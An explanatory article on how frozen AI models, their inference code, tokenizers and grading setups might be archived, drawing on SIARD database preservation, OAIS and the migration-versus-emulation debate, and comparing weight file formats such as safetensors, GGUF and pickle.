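# Archiving frozen AI models so that safety evaluations can be re-run decades later

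## What would it mean to re-run a safety evaluation decades later?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something it should not do, such as helping a user build a weapon or deceiving the people who rely on it. Developers test a model before releasing it and publish the results, and governments and outside testers run their own evaluations. Each result applies only to the version tested. Developers have often withdrawn that version a few years later, and then nobody outside the company can check the result.

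Archivists have met a similar problem with relational databases, which hold their data in linked tables and normally need the program that created them. SIARD (Software Independent Archival of Relational Databases), an open format that the Swiss Federal Archives first developed, avoids this by rewriting the tables as text that describes its own structure. Archivists might be able to do something similar for an AI model and its tests, so that someone in 2056 could repeat an evaluation from 2026. That depends on what an evaluation consists of and what "repeat" means.

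### From a request to a score

Testers evaluate a language model when it is frozen, meaning that training is over and its weights no longer change. The weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that determine what the model does. Running the model also requires inference code, a separate program that uses the weights to turn an input into an output. Developers usually build this program on a framework, a general software library such as PyTorch.

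The inference code first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then carries out a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights and arrives at one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and calculates again to get the next, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Under greedy decoding it always takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise it draws at random, and a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ has the probability

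exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the tester chooses. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the draw favours the higher one by about 2.7 to 1, and at 0.5 by about 7.4 to 1. Every pick becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token near the start can turn a refusal into a set of instructions.

Suppose a safety test consists of 1,000 harmful requests that the model should refuse. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, wraps each request in the fixed text that the model's input format requires, may add a standing instruction, and passes the result to the inference code with a temperature and a maximum length. A person could then judge whether each answer is a refusal or real help, but testers often give this job to a grader model, a second AI model with its own weights, inference code and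 written instructions. If the grader model marks 30 answers as harmful, the harness reports a score of 3 percent.

That 3 percent score depends on the whole chain, including the grading instructions. An answer that opens with a warning and then gives half the recipe might be graded as a refusal under one set of instructions and as help under another. With enough such answers, changing the instructions could move the score from 3 percent to 5 percent even though the model is the same. An archive with only the weights would therefore not be enough to re-run the test.

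### Three aims behind one word

People who want a "re-runnable" evaluation may be after quite different things.

The strictest kind is an exact re-run, which reproduces every output token of the original. If the answers in the example average 300 tokens, all 300,000 token choices have to match those made in 2026. A court or a regulator might want this to check a past claim. For example, the developer might have reported 3 percent, and lawyers in 2056 might say that the true figure was 20 percent and that the developer invented the saved answers. A re-run that matched those answers token for token would almost settle the dispute. A mismatch would prove much less, because a change of chip or software can alter tokens even if nobody lied.

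In an equivalent re-run, the outputs may differ, but the measured results agree within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 27 or 34 harmful answers out of 1,000 would match the original 30. This is enough for a researcher who compares model generations by giving a model from 2026 and one from 2056 the same 1,000 requests under the same conditions, because the wording of any single answer hardly matters. The court might accept an equivalent re-run too, since a new result of 3.4 percent is good evidence against an allegation of 20 percent.

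A new test is an evaluation written later and run on the old model, so there is no earlier result to match. An investigator in 2040 might discover that an unusual way of phrasing a request defeats a model's safeguards, and want to know how many earlier models had the same flaw while millions of people were using them. In *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on withdrawn models, Vale expects that researchers will discover characteristics in hindsight and want to look for them in older systems. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the essay adds that many theoretical arguments for expecting misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, lead to predictions about how models should compare with one another, and that testing those predictions requires old models that still run.

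A new test doesn't need the old requests, answers or grader model. But the investigator needs some reason to believe that the revived model behaves as it did in 2026, and the obvious way to get one is to do an equivalent re-run of an old test first. So even people with no interest in the old tests' results have a reason to keep the tests.

### Keeping the means to read the bits

Digital archives commonly plan their work around the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that grew out of archiving data from space missions. The first edition came out in 2002, according to Dublin Core, and the third and current one is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). OAIS supplies a vocabulary and a list of duties, but doesn't prescribe software or file formats. It is based on the idea that preserved bits are useless unless the archive also preserves whatever people need to interpret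 them.

CCSDS (2020), a draft of the current edition of OAIS by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, gives the example of a string of bits that becomes information once a description explains how to read it as temperatures in degrees Celsius. OAIS calls such a description Representation Information. It is usually digital too, so it needs its own description, and the result is a network of descriptions. The archive can stop adding to the network once the descriptions rely only on what the intended users already know. That knowledge can change over time, and the draft lists such changes among the hazards of long storage, along with changes in technology.

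Interpreting a file of weights requires several layers of other information. A user has to know how the file encodes each number, which numbers belong to which table, and in what order to multiply the tables. The inference code specifies the order, but only for someone who can read or run it, and it calls a framework, which calls the chip maker's libraries. An engineer in 2026 has all of this installed and is unlikely to think to write it down.

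The 2025 edition also adds the "Preservation Objective", which the draft defines as a specific achievable aim that someone can carry out with the preserved object. According to ISO's foreword, this lets an archive test more consistently whether users can understand what it holds. An exact re-run, an equivalent re-run and a new test are three such objectives for much the same files, but they require different amounts of work. An archive cannot tell whether it has succeeded unless it has said which of them it accepts.

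### Migration or emulation

Archives have two main ways to keep a digital object usable after the software it depends on becomes obsolete. Migration converts the object to a format that current software can read. Emulation leaves the object unchanged and uses new software to imitate the old machine or software.

The best-known case for emulation is Rothenberg's *Avoiding Technological Quicksand* (1999), a report for the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR). He argued that a digital document exists only through the software that displays it, so the reliable way to recover the document is to run that software. He thought migration, the repeated conversion of files to newer formats, was close to wishful thinking. Nobody can predict when the next format will arrive or how hard the conversion will be, he argued, and every conversion risks losing something. If an archive misses one,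 there may be no software left that can read the old format. He compared a chain of conversions to translating Homer into English by way of every language in between.

His alternative was to store the original file, unaltered, with its application program and operating system. The bundle would also include a readable explanation of how to open it and a specification of the old computer, detailed enough for a future programmer to write an emulator, a program that imitates that computer. One specification would serve every document that ran on that type of computer. In *An Experiment in Using Emulation to Preserve Digital Publications*, Rothenberg (2000) described a first trial for the Dutch national library. He reported that publications running under off-the-shelf emulators, including a Windows 95 CD on a Macintosh, were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. The trial was small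 and informal, and he called it far from conclusive.

One passage of the 1999 report bears directly on SIARD. Advocates of standard formats had cited the relational database as their model case: all such databases rest on the same mathematics, so an archive should be able to translate any of them into a common form without loss. Rothenberg answered that real products add features outside the mathematics, which the translation drops. He also called the relational database "actually unique", because no other kind of digital document had a formal foundation to build a standard on. SIARD's method may therefore be hard to apply to other kinds of document. Still, a frozen model is a list of numbers plus a defined sequence of arithmetic, so it has a better claim to a formal foundation than the spreadsheets and word-processor files he had in mind. Experiments would have to test whether that claim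 holds on real chips, which round numbers in different ways.

The main reply came within months, when Bearman (1999) argued in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records* that emulation preserves the wrong thing. If an employer's entire personnel system were emulated fifty years from now, he wrote, it would provide no record of anyone's employment, only the means to produce documents that look like the ones the system could have produced. He located the evidence in the system's actual inputs and outputs, such as the entry for a promotion or a paycheck, and argued that an archive should capture these at the time, with their context, and migrate them as formats change. He also pointed out that emulation needs proprietary specifications from many companies, and that if translation always loses information, emulation does too.

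Bearman is right about much of what a court would want. If the dispute is over what the model answered to request 412 on a certain day in 2026, the saved answer, sealed at the time, is better evidence than anything a revived model produces in 2056. Saved answers also take little storage, since 300,000 tokens of English come to little more than a megabyte. But a court can't tell from saved answers whether the developer ran the test five times and kept the best result, and someone has to run the model to get an answer to a request that wasn't in the original test. Bearman made an exception for records that are "themselves executable code", and a frozen model with its inference code is very nearly one.

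In CLIR's *The State of Digital Preservation* (2002), Kenneth Thibodeau asked what must stay the same for an object to count as preserved. Supporters of emulation had cited the periodic table, because the wrong software can ruin its layout. Thibodeau replied that the table is older than computers and that any format that keeps the grid preserves the table. An archive must preserve the essential attributes but can lose the others. For a safety evaluation, the essential attributes depend on the aim. An exact re-run must reproduce every token, while an equivalent one need only reproduce the rate of harmful answers.

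In practice, most archives chose migration. Rosenthal (2015), in *Talk on Emulation at CNI*, said this was because emulation at first required more expertise than the scholars who wanted the material had. Then teams at Freiburg, Carnegie Mellon and the Internet Archive made emulators usable through ordinary web pages, and by 2015 the Internet Archive's software library held nearly 36,000 items, the oldest a game from 1962. Dietrich, Kim and colleagues call the choice between migration and emulation a "false dichotomy". Rosenthal also described a problem that affects both methods. Older programs had clear boundaries, but newer ones call services elsewhere on the network, so it is hard to say where the archived object ends. An evaluation whose grader model runs on another company's servers has the same problem.

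### Why the question has come up for AI

The public can use many leading models only as hosted services, sending requests over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. When the developer retires such a model, everyone outside loses access at once. Vale's main example is the model behind the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which is described in news reports and papers but which no outside researcher can now run, test or compare with a newer one. Updates can also change a model's behavior before it is retired. In *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, Tonkin and Tourte describe a researcher who found that a system behaved quite differently after an update, and they see a general "paucity of best practice" in the area.

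In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) called on developers and policy makers to balance a company's reasonable interest in restricting old models against the value of research across versions. According to Vale, they proposed that the law could avoid penalizing developers for keeping outdated models available, that developers could restore an old model on request at the user's expense, or that a public body could host the models. Vale finds these proposals reasonable but unrealistic. Companies gain nothing from them, charges would exclude people without money, and a developer could refuse a journalist working on an exposé. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since made its own promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*.

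Proposals of this sort address access, but not how to package a model so that it still runs once the developer, the framework and the chips are gone. One blog post from the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, describes the preservation of AI as "something we've barely even begun to think about". Another concedes that it "may be a flight of fancy".

No published specification appears to do for AI models what SIARD does for databases. The closest efforts serve other purposes. An IEEE standard (2021) covers a common way to represent and package models so they can be run, stored and distributed efficiently, but its abstract does not mention long-term preservation. OMG's *Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards* describes an effort to create a format for exchanging neural networks between tools.

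Particle physicists come closer in practice, because they want to reuse published analyses that contain trained models. In *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view*, a talk on one of the large experiments at CERN, Procter (2025) discussed why such analyses are difficult to re-run years later, partly because software dependencies change. In *Machine learning preservation in CMS*, Hiltbrand (2025) presented another experiment's recommendations for preserving models and the material needed to validate them. These are sound practices for one laboratory's analyses, but they are not a general archival format. No such standard exists yet for AI models, so a proposal for an equivalent of SIARD has to argue by analogy from another field.

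## How does SIARD preserve a database, and what does it leave out?

A database product such as Oracle or Microsoft SQL Server keeps its tables in its own internal format. Other products can't read that format, and a later version of the same product may have to convert it before reading it, according to Francis, Fowler and colleagues' *SIARD Research 2014-15 Report* (2016), a study by the public archive of Victoria in Australia. SIARD avoids this problem by copying the database while it still works. A program logs in to the running database as one of its users, reads the tables and structure that user is allowed to see, and writes them to a file. Decades later, someone can load the file into whatever database product is then in use and search it there.

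### What the file contains

The DILCIS Board, the European body that now maintains the format, sets out the current rules in its *SIARD Format Specification* (2021), which describes version 2.2. A SIARD file is an ordinary ZIP file containing two folders. The header folder holds metadata.xml, which describes the whole database, and a schema that lists what metadata.xml may contain, so that a program can check it. The content folder holds one file of rows for each table, with a schema for checking it. All these files use XML, a text format that labels every piece of data with a tag in angle brackets, so a person can read them in a text editor.

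The specification's sample database has a table of employees and a table of departments. Cut down to a few columns, and with invented people, the rows look like this:

```
table0.xml (DEPARTMENTS)
<row><c1>10</c1><c2>Accounts</c2></row>

table1.xml (EMPLOYEES)
<row><c1>101</c1><c2>Meier</c2><c3>10</c3></row>
<row><c1>102</c1><c2>Rossi</c2></row>
```

The tags c1, c2 and c3 stand for the first, second and third column. The explanation of the 10 in Meier's row is in metadata.xml, which describes the third column and its link to the other table roughly as follows:

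```
<column>
  <name>DEPT</name>
  <type>DECIMAL(4)</type>
  <typeOriginal>NUMBER</typeOriginal>
  <description>Where the person works</description>
</column>

<foreignKey>
  <name>EMP_TO_DEPT</name>
  <referencedTable>DEPARTMENTS</referencedTable>
  <reference>
    <column>DEPT</column>
    <referenced>ID</referenced>
  </reference>
</foreignKey>
```

A reader without database software can tell from these lines that Meier works in Accounts. Rossi's row has no c3, which is how the format records an empty cell. A c3 with nothing between its tags would instead represent text with no characters in it. The format has to distinguish the two cases because database products treat them differently.

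### Removing what belongs to the vendor

NUMBER is Oracle's own name for a data type. SIARD requires the tool to give every ordinary column a type from SQL:2008, the 2008 edition of the international standard for SQL, the language for defining and querying relational databases. The tool can also record the vendor's type, as in the example, but this is optional.

A person sometimes has to choose the right standard type for a column. *Providing Authentic Long-term Archival Access to Complex Relational Data* (Heuscher, Järmann and colleagues, 2004) describes an early SIARD program and gives the example of a column whose type was called MY_TYPE. The program couldn't match MY_TYPE to a standard type and would not create the archive until the user had decided what to do. A user who checked the original database would have found that MY_TYPE could be converted to text of up to ten characters without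 any loss, and could have entered a rule for that conversion. When no standard type fits, the user has to accept a conversion that may lose information or leave the column out.

The tool also converts older character encodings to Unicode, the international standard that assigns a number to each character, and writes the few characters that XML does not allow as numeric codes. It records dates and times in Coordinated Universal Time.

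The tool also writes out the database's keys. A primary key is the column that identifies each row, and a foreign key is a column that points to a row in another table. The specification requires the data to be consistent with these keys. If an employee's row pointed to department 99 and no such department existed, the file would break this rule even if every tag were in the right place.

A reader may still not understand the contents. Descriptions of tables and columns are optional, so a valid file may have a column called STATUS that contains 1, 2 and 7 with no explanation of what they mean. Francis and colleagues found no documentation for the government databases they worked on, and in most cases the staff who had helped develop them had left. Lindley's *Database Preservation Evaluation Report* cites a 2011 study by the National Archives of the Netherlands, which found that there were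 enough tools but that people didn't know enough about what the data had meant in the agency's work. The DILCIS Board therefore has a second set of rules for the archival package around a SIARD file, in which it recommends explaining coded values, drawing a diagram of the system and documenting its legal context.

### Binary objects stay binary

A database cell can also hold a large object, such as a photograph, a video or a word-processor document. SIARD exempts these objects from its rule that everything must be XML. The tool may write one into the table file, but it keeps them in separate binary files to limit the size of the XML, according to *SIARD Suite 2.2*, the Swiss Federal Archives' manual for the main SIARD program. The table then holds only each file's location and length.

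These files may also be stored outside the ZIP file. *The benefits of database preservation using SIARD Format Version 2.0* (Ohnesorge, Mérinat and Büchler, 2015), a set of slides from the Swiss Federal Archives, shows that version 2.0 added this option. Version 2.2 added rules for spreading the files over many folders and for splitting a very large file into numbered parts. It also covers files that the original database only linked to. As an example of why archives need this, the specification describes a column with driving-licence pictures of five million people.

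SIARD doesn't convert the contents of a large object. If a cell held a 1997 word-processor document, the archive holds the same document, and someone else has to make sure people can still open it. The metadata can optionally state the file type. Ohnesorge and colleagues see an advantage in storing large objects as separate files, because an archive can then migrate them to a newer format more easily or require particular formats from the start.

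A file of model weights would fall under this exception. As with a video, SIARD would keep the file's bits, location and length but no description of how to interpret the bits. For SIARD to preserve more than that, an archivist would first have to convert the weights into tables of numbers.

### Programs kept as text, or not at all

Many databases contain small programs, called stored procedures, as well as data. FranceArchives' *Annexe 4 : description technique du jeu de test*, an annex to a French study of SIARD, gives a simple example that checks whether a supplier is already in the table before adding it. Stored procedures are usually written in a language specific to one vendor, such as Oracle's PL/SQL.

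SIARD treats stored procedures as optional description. For each procedure, metadata.xml can hold the original source code and, if someone has written one, a version in standard SQL. The specification requires neither, and it doesn't provide a way to make the code run again. In its excerpt from a sample file, the entry for a function that deals with phone numbers lists the function's name, inputs and result type, but no code. The early program that Heuscher and colleagues described kept the text of code it couldn't convert to standard SQL, but they said that nobody could later make that code run in a database again.

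This is deliberate, as one of the principles on Ohnesorge and colleagues' slides is "Preserve primary data, not code". Much of the code in a database controls changes, for example by rejecting a negative salary or logging who edited a row. Nobody will change a consistent database once it is in the archive, so Ohnesorge and colleagues consider it optional to preserve the rules that kept it consistent.

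By the same reasoning, an archive of a frozen model could drop the training code, because the weights no longer change. It would still need the inference code, because the weights can't produce any output without it. SIARD's designers could leave code out because the record they wanted was in the tables, and a reader can learn where Meier works from the table alone.

SIARD does not preserve programs outside the database. For example, if a personnel application calculates each employee's holiday from the date of hiring, SIARD preserves the date but not the rule, because the rule is in the application. The French annex gives examples from Microsoft Access, which combines a database with the forms and small programs that people use to work with it. SIARD Suite, the main SIARD program, does not archive Access forms, macros or modules.

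Klaus Rechert, a specialist in emulation, raised this at a workshop recorded in *Databases for 2080*. He said that when part of the logic is in the front end, an archive has to put some effort into reconstructing it so that future users get the same results from the same queries. The packaging rules offer a weaker remedy. They recommend documenting the main dialogues between system and user, down to the columns involved, and they allow screenshots and videos. They also suggest that the agency and the archive agree on a list of the most useful queries and store these with the data. An archive can also keep the vendor's own export of the database next to the SIARD file, in case someone later wants to compare the two.

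An evaluation harness is in the same position as the personnel application, and screenshots of it would not let anyone repeat the test.

### From a prototype to version 2.2

The Swiss Federal Archives had a working prototype of SIARD by 2004. Heuscher and colleagues tried it on databases of up to 250 tables and 250,000 rows, and had the most trouble with vendors' non-standard additions to SQL. Version 1.0 of the format, developed by the firm Enter AG, followed in 2007. In 2013 the format became a standard of eCH, the Swiss e-government standards association.

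Version 2.0 moved from SQL:1999 to SQL:2008 and added compression and support for user-defined data types. The specification's version history lists it as withdrawn because of errors and ambiguities that might have caused practical problems in the long term. Version 2.0 may no longer be used, although 1.0 is still allowed. Version 2.1, which the Swiss developed with the European project E-ARK, replaced 2.0 in 2018, and the DILCIS Board approved 2.2 in August 2021.

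Strangers must be able to interpret a SIARD file without help, so the format can't be very ambiguous. Removing the ambiguity evidently took several attempts, and even version 2.2 contains an inconsistency. Its rules call for XML 1.0, but its list of standards gives XML 1.1. This matters little because the two versions differ mainly in which characters they allow. But SIARD describes nothing more complex than tables, and an equivalent format for AI models would have to specify far more.

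The Swiss Federal Archives still maintain SIARD Suite, which creates and loads SIARD files. It was closed-source when Lindley tested it in 2012 and is now open source. The project page, *siard-suite*, shows release 2.2.167 on 17 August 2026 and support for six database products: PostgreSQL, MySQL, Oracle, SQL Server, DB2 and Access. According to the Swiss Federal Archives, the program can read files in older versions of the format and converts them to 2.2 when a user saves a change. SIARD therefore reduces migration to an occasional step from one published text format to the next.

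There are other SIARD programs, but a speaker at the *Databases for 2080* workshop warned that SIARD products behave differently, so an archive has to choose carefully. At the same workshop, Damir Bulic, whose company sells database conversion software, predicted that SIARD would no longer be useful in five years because databases are growing. He complained that XML is wordy and that several processes can't write to a single ZIP file at once. Luis Faria, who co-wrote the specification, replied that SIARD already supported several terabytes and was gaining ways to split a database across files. He thought a file that documents itself and doesn't depend on a particular set of technologies was worth some loss of speed.

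Bulic has a commercial interest, but the complaint about size has some merit. A 5.5-gigabyte SIARD file in Victoria had 7.7 million lines, and the only text editor that could open it could do little else with it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes.

### Tests of loading the data again

The Swiss Federal Archives have used SIARD since 2007 and report that many other archives also use it. Denmark's national archives have accepted databases in a modified version of SIARD since September 2010, according to Lindley. Staff from the national archives of Denmark, Norway, Estonia, Slovenia and Hungary helped write or review version 2.2. In Britain, The National Archives (2022) added it to their registry of file formats, which archives use to identify the files they hold.

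Victoria's study is the best test of whether data can move from one vendor's product to another's. Francis and colleagues converted databases from Access, SQL Server, MySQL and Oracle to SIARD, and loaded SIARD files into all of these except Access. One database of about 1.5 gigabytes took 4.7 minutes to export from Oracle and 8 minutes to load into SQL Server. They met no performance limits with their databases, the largest of which was about 5 gigabytes. SIARD Suite couldn't read Ingres, an older product that one government department used, so they moved that data to SQL Server or MySQL before converting it.

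Checking the result was harder than making it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's bytes, shows whether two files are identical, but it doesn't help here because another database product stores the same values as different bytes. A program called KOST-Val can confirm that a SIARD file has the right form, but not that its data is right. Francis and colleagues therefore connected to both databases at once and subtracted each table from its counterpart, leaving only the rows without a match. They called the results promising, though the method needs data types that match well enough to compare. It also needs the original database, which is one reason they wanted the agency that owned the data to do the check before handing anything over, while the old system was still there and people who knew it could judge the result.

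Lindley looked at what goes missing. He compared SIARD Suite with CHRONOS, a commercial archiving product, using an Oracle database filled with order records from a standard benchmark and some large objects. When someone loads a SIARD archive into a database product, he reported, only the tables and their contents come back, and the program tries to restore the primary and foreign keys. The following do not return:

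- views, which are stored queries that behave like tables
- stored procedures
- triggers, which are programs that run when data changes
- user accounts
- check constraints, which are rules on permitted values

Some of these remain in metadata.xml as text, while others are left out of the archive. The format has a place for triggers, for instance, but SIARD Suite did not archive them, on the grounds that they matter only in a live database.

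CHRONOS extracted more kinds of object than SIARD and scored better on most of Lindley's criteria, but like SIARD it did not restore views, procedures or triggers. Lindley suggests that this can be seen as a safety feature, because moving code between vendors, or even between two versions of Oracle, could cause serious inconsistencies. If so, the loss is due more to the code than to any weakness of SIARD. Lindley gave both products only 3 points out of 10 for specifying what information a conversion loses. In an archive, that is a worse fault than the loss itself, because a later user may not know that anything is missing. The scores are one evaluator's judgment of the software as it was in 2012, and the part of the study that applied them to a customer's needs is confidential.

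On these results Rothenberg was right that translation drops the vendors' extra features, but the tables come through.

All of this evidence comes from moving data between products that exist at the same time. Archives intend to keep SIARD 1.0 files for several decades, but none is yet twenty years old, so nobody has opened one after that long.

### Why the tables come through

Oracle, SQL Server and PostgreSQL have different developers and store data in different ways, but they share the same basic concepts, such as tables, rows and foreign keys. The SQL standard, which is public and implemented by many products, defines these concepts. An archive that keeps its data in the standard's terms doesn't depend on any one program. If all of today's products disappeared, a programmer with the SIARD specification and the SQL standard could write a new program to read the archive.

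A query also has a right answer. In the small database above, a query for the employees who work in Accounts should return Meier, and a product that returns anything else has a fault. The comparison in Victoria made sense because when two products disagreed about a row, somebody could find out which was wrong.

The SQL standard leaves many details to vendors. Heuscher and colleagues counted 381 items in the 1999 edition that each vendor may define for itself, and another 137 that depend on the implementation. A vendor can claim to follow the standard as long as it documents its choices on the 381, and most vendors also add features that the standard doesn't have. As a result, people can rarely move SQL code between products without major changes. Heuscher and colleagues considered defining a restricted "SQL for archiving", like the version of PDF that archives use, but decided that the standard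 left too much open. They concluded that standard SQL works for preservation only with special tools that translate each vendor's dialect and record whatever they can't translate.

Even simple arithmetic can differ between database products. For the average of the whole numbers 1 and 2, SQL Server returns 1 and PostgreSQL returns 1.5. SIARD avoids most of these differences because it archives only the values, which are the same in both products, and leaves calculations to the future user. But a safety evaluation consists almost entirely of calculations, so an archive of a model cannot leave them out.

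## Does storing the weights as plain text help?

Storing a model's weights as plain text would let anyone read them in a text editor, as they can a SIARD file, but the reader would learn almost nothing about the model. Developers store weights as binary numbers, which look like gibberish in an editor. Converting them to text is easy and need not lose any information, but it makes a very large file even larger.

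### What a weight file contains

The weights of a model are grouped into arrays, which are tables of numbers with one or more dimensions. A large model has hundreds or thousands of arrays. To load one, a program needs its name, its shape (such as 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns), the type of number it contains and its bytes.

Hugging Face, a company with a large website for sharing models, developed a format called safetensors that stores these things and little else. Under the specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, this would be a complete file for one array of four numbers:

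```
40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
80 3F 00 C0 00 3F 20 3E
```

The line breaks are only for legibility, and the first and last lines show each byte as two hexadecimal characters. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, with the least significant byte first, so the length here is hexadecimal 40, or 64 bytes. A program that assumed the opposite order would read the length as more than four quintillion bytes.

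The header follows, in JSON, a text format. Here it has 57 characters, and seven spaces pad it to 64. It describes an array called w, with two rows and two columns of BF16 numbers. The array starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 8.

The last eight bytes are the numbers 1, −2, 0.5 and 0.15625, row by row. BF16 uses one bit for the sign *s*, eight bits for an exponent *e* and seven for a fraction *f*. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

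(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*/128)

The final two bytes, put in the right order, make hexadecimal 3E20. That gives *s* = 0, *e* = 124 and *f* = 32, so the number is 2⁻³ × 1.25 = 0.15625. The specification doesn't include the formula, and the header contains only the label BF16. An archive therefore has to keep a definition of BF16 too, as OAIS would require.

The rules are strict enough to prevent most misreadings. The arrays must fill the data block without gaps, and no two may have the same name. Hugging Face counts about 400 lines of code in the library, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data. A future programmer could write a new reader from the specification fairly quickly.

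However, the layout has no field for its own version, and under the specification, the byte order and the treatment of unusual JSON may later change. An archive should therefore store the specification as it stood when the developer wrote the file.

The safetensors format no longer belongs to one company. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that the trademark, repository and governance had passed to the Linux Foundation, though two Hugging Face employees still lead the work. The release list for the library (Patry, Georges and De Kok, 2022) shows version 0.8.0 in June 2026 and a release candidate for 0.9.0 in September.

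### GGUF and pickle

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program that made it practical to run language models on ordinary computers. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a single file should contain everything needed to load a model. The file starts with the letters GGUF and a version number, currently 3, followed by the model's settings, which can include the whole vocabulary. A list of the model's arrays follows, and then the numbers in them.

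That is closer to what an archive needs, but GGUF is harder to read without the right documents. It stores the settings in binary and gives each number type a code, such as 30 for BF16. Codes 4 and 5 once stood for two 4-bit types that the software no longer supports. In *Enum GgmlType*, the documentation of one programming interface, code 40 normally stands for NVFP4, a 4-bit type. If the programmer turns on an option for another company's models, 40 stands for Q1_0 instead, and NVFP4 has code 42. According to the specification, a reader also cannot determine a file's byte order.

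Willison (2026) reported in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that the company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February. The lead developers of both formats now work for the same company, so the formats' governance is less independent than it looks.

Python's own method for saving objects, pickle, is the worst of the three for an archive. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and Python's *pickle* documentation warns that a malicious file can run any code on the computer that opens it. The file also records functions and classes by name only. If a researcher saves a whole model as an object of a class called ChatModel, the file contains the weights but not the code that defines the class, so loading fails unless the same class is available under the same name. Python has had six versions of the format, and the newest became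 the default with Python 3.14. Later releases of Python should still read the older versions, but they can't load the model if the class is missing.

Pickle is still widely used. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the standard save function uses it by default, inside a ZIP file that normally holds the numbers as separate binary files. Since version 2.6, the loading function accepts only plain arrays and a few other basic types unless the user overrides this. PyTorch also recommends saving only the named arrays, not the whole model object. An archive that receives a pickle file should convert it to a simpler format while the original code still runs.

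### How large the text would be

A model with one trillion weights in BF16 uses two bytes per weight. The weights can be written as text in several ways. Hexadecimal uses two characters for each byte. Base64, a common way to put binary data into text files, uses four characters for every three bytes. Decimal is the only one of these that a person could read as a number, and a value such as -1.016e-02 takes about ten characters, including the space after it.

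| Way of writing the weights | Bytes per weight | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw BF16 | 2 | 2 TB |
| Base64 | 2.7 | 2.7 TB |
| Hexadecimal | 4 | 4 TB |
| Decimal | about 10 | about 10 TB |
| Decimal, one weight per row in SIARD's tags | about 30 | about 30 TB |

Decimal text can store weights exactly if it has enough digits. A decimal with *N* significant digits can identify every number that has *p* significant bits as long as 10^(*N* − 1) is greater than 2^*p*. BF16 has eight significant bits, counting a leading 1 that it doesn't store, so four digits are enough, because 1,000 is greater than 256. Three digits are not enough, because the neighbouring BF16 values 1.015625 and 1.0234375 would both round to 1.02. With four digits, they become 1.016 and 1.023.

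Jelinek (2022) tested this in *[PATCH] libstdc++*, a change to a widely used C++ library. His program wrote each of the 65,536 possible BF16 patterns as a short decimal and read it back. The only patterns that changed were codes for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. A working model's weights shouldn't include any of these codes.

Storing the weights as decimals would take about five times the space. It would spare a future reader from needing the definition of BF16, but that fits in a paragraph, which the archive can store as text. Compression would recover much of the space, but the compressed file would be binary again. Nobody would read the numbers themselves, since at one per second that would take almost 32,000 years.

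SIARD itself keeps photographs and videos in binary, and safetensors similarly puts a text description in front of binary data. This arrangement seems right for weights. An archivist could also record the first few values of each array in decimal, so that a future programmer can check that new software reads the weights correctly. This would add only a few kilobytes and give most of the benefit of text.

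### Weights have no meaning on their own

The text in a SIARD file is useful because the data has meaning on its own, as when Meier's row records where a person works. The number 0.15625 in row 2,000 of an array of weights doesn't record a fact, and it has an effect only when the inference code multiplies it by another number and adds the result to thousands of others.

The same model can even have different weights. In a simple network with inputs *x*ᵢ, weights *w*ⱼᵢ and *v*ⱼ, and a function *f* that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is

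*y* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *f*(Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ *x*ᵢ)

If someone doubles all the weights leading into one unit and halves the weight leading out of it, the model's output stays the same for every input. Swapping two units along with all their weights doesn't change the output either. Two files could therefore differ in almost every number and still define the same model, whereas changing the numbers in a table of employees this way would make the table false.

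Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained model do, and they have made some progress. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes methods that split the weights into components, with the aim that only a few matter for any given input and a researcher can remove the others with little effect on the output. These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, although the best way to divide a network is still unclear. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao and Pruinelli (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. They linked each component to the information it reads or writes, and recovered the mechanisms behind a well-studied task in which a model works out which person in a sentence receives something.

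This is useful work, but it explains particular mechanisms, not a whole model. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* introduces the company's research in this area by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. Even with an excellent explanation of a model, someone would still have to run the calculation to get its answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

### What must accompany the weights

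Part of the calculation depends on small pieces of data that are often stored in separate files from the weights. If these data are missing or wrong, even perfect inference code will give wrong answers.

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, which selects a row in the model's first array. Suppose the original vocabulary has "not" as number 5,000 and "now" as 5,001, but the archive holds a version with the two swapped. The model will then process "do not" as "do now". The rules for cutting up text also matter. The GGUF specification warns that other implementations of a tokenizer may be less accurate than the original and recommends using the original where possible.

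Special tokens mark things such as the beginning and end of a text. Only some models are meant to receive a marker at the start of every input. In the files for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a setting turned this marker off, but the tokenizer's rules added it. An archive with both files would have to record which one the developer's system followed.

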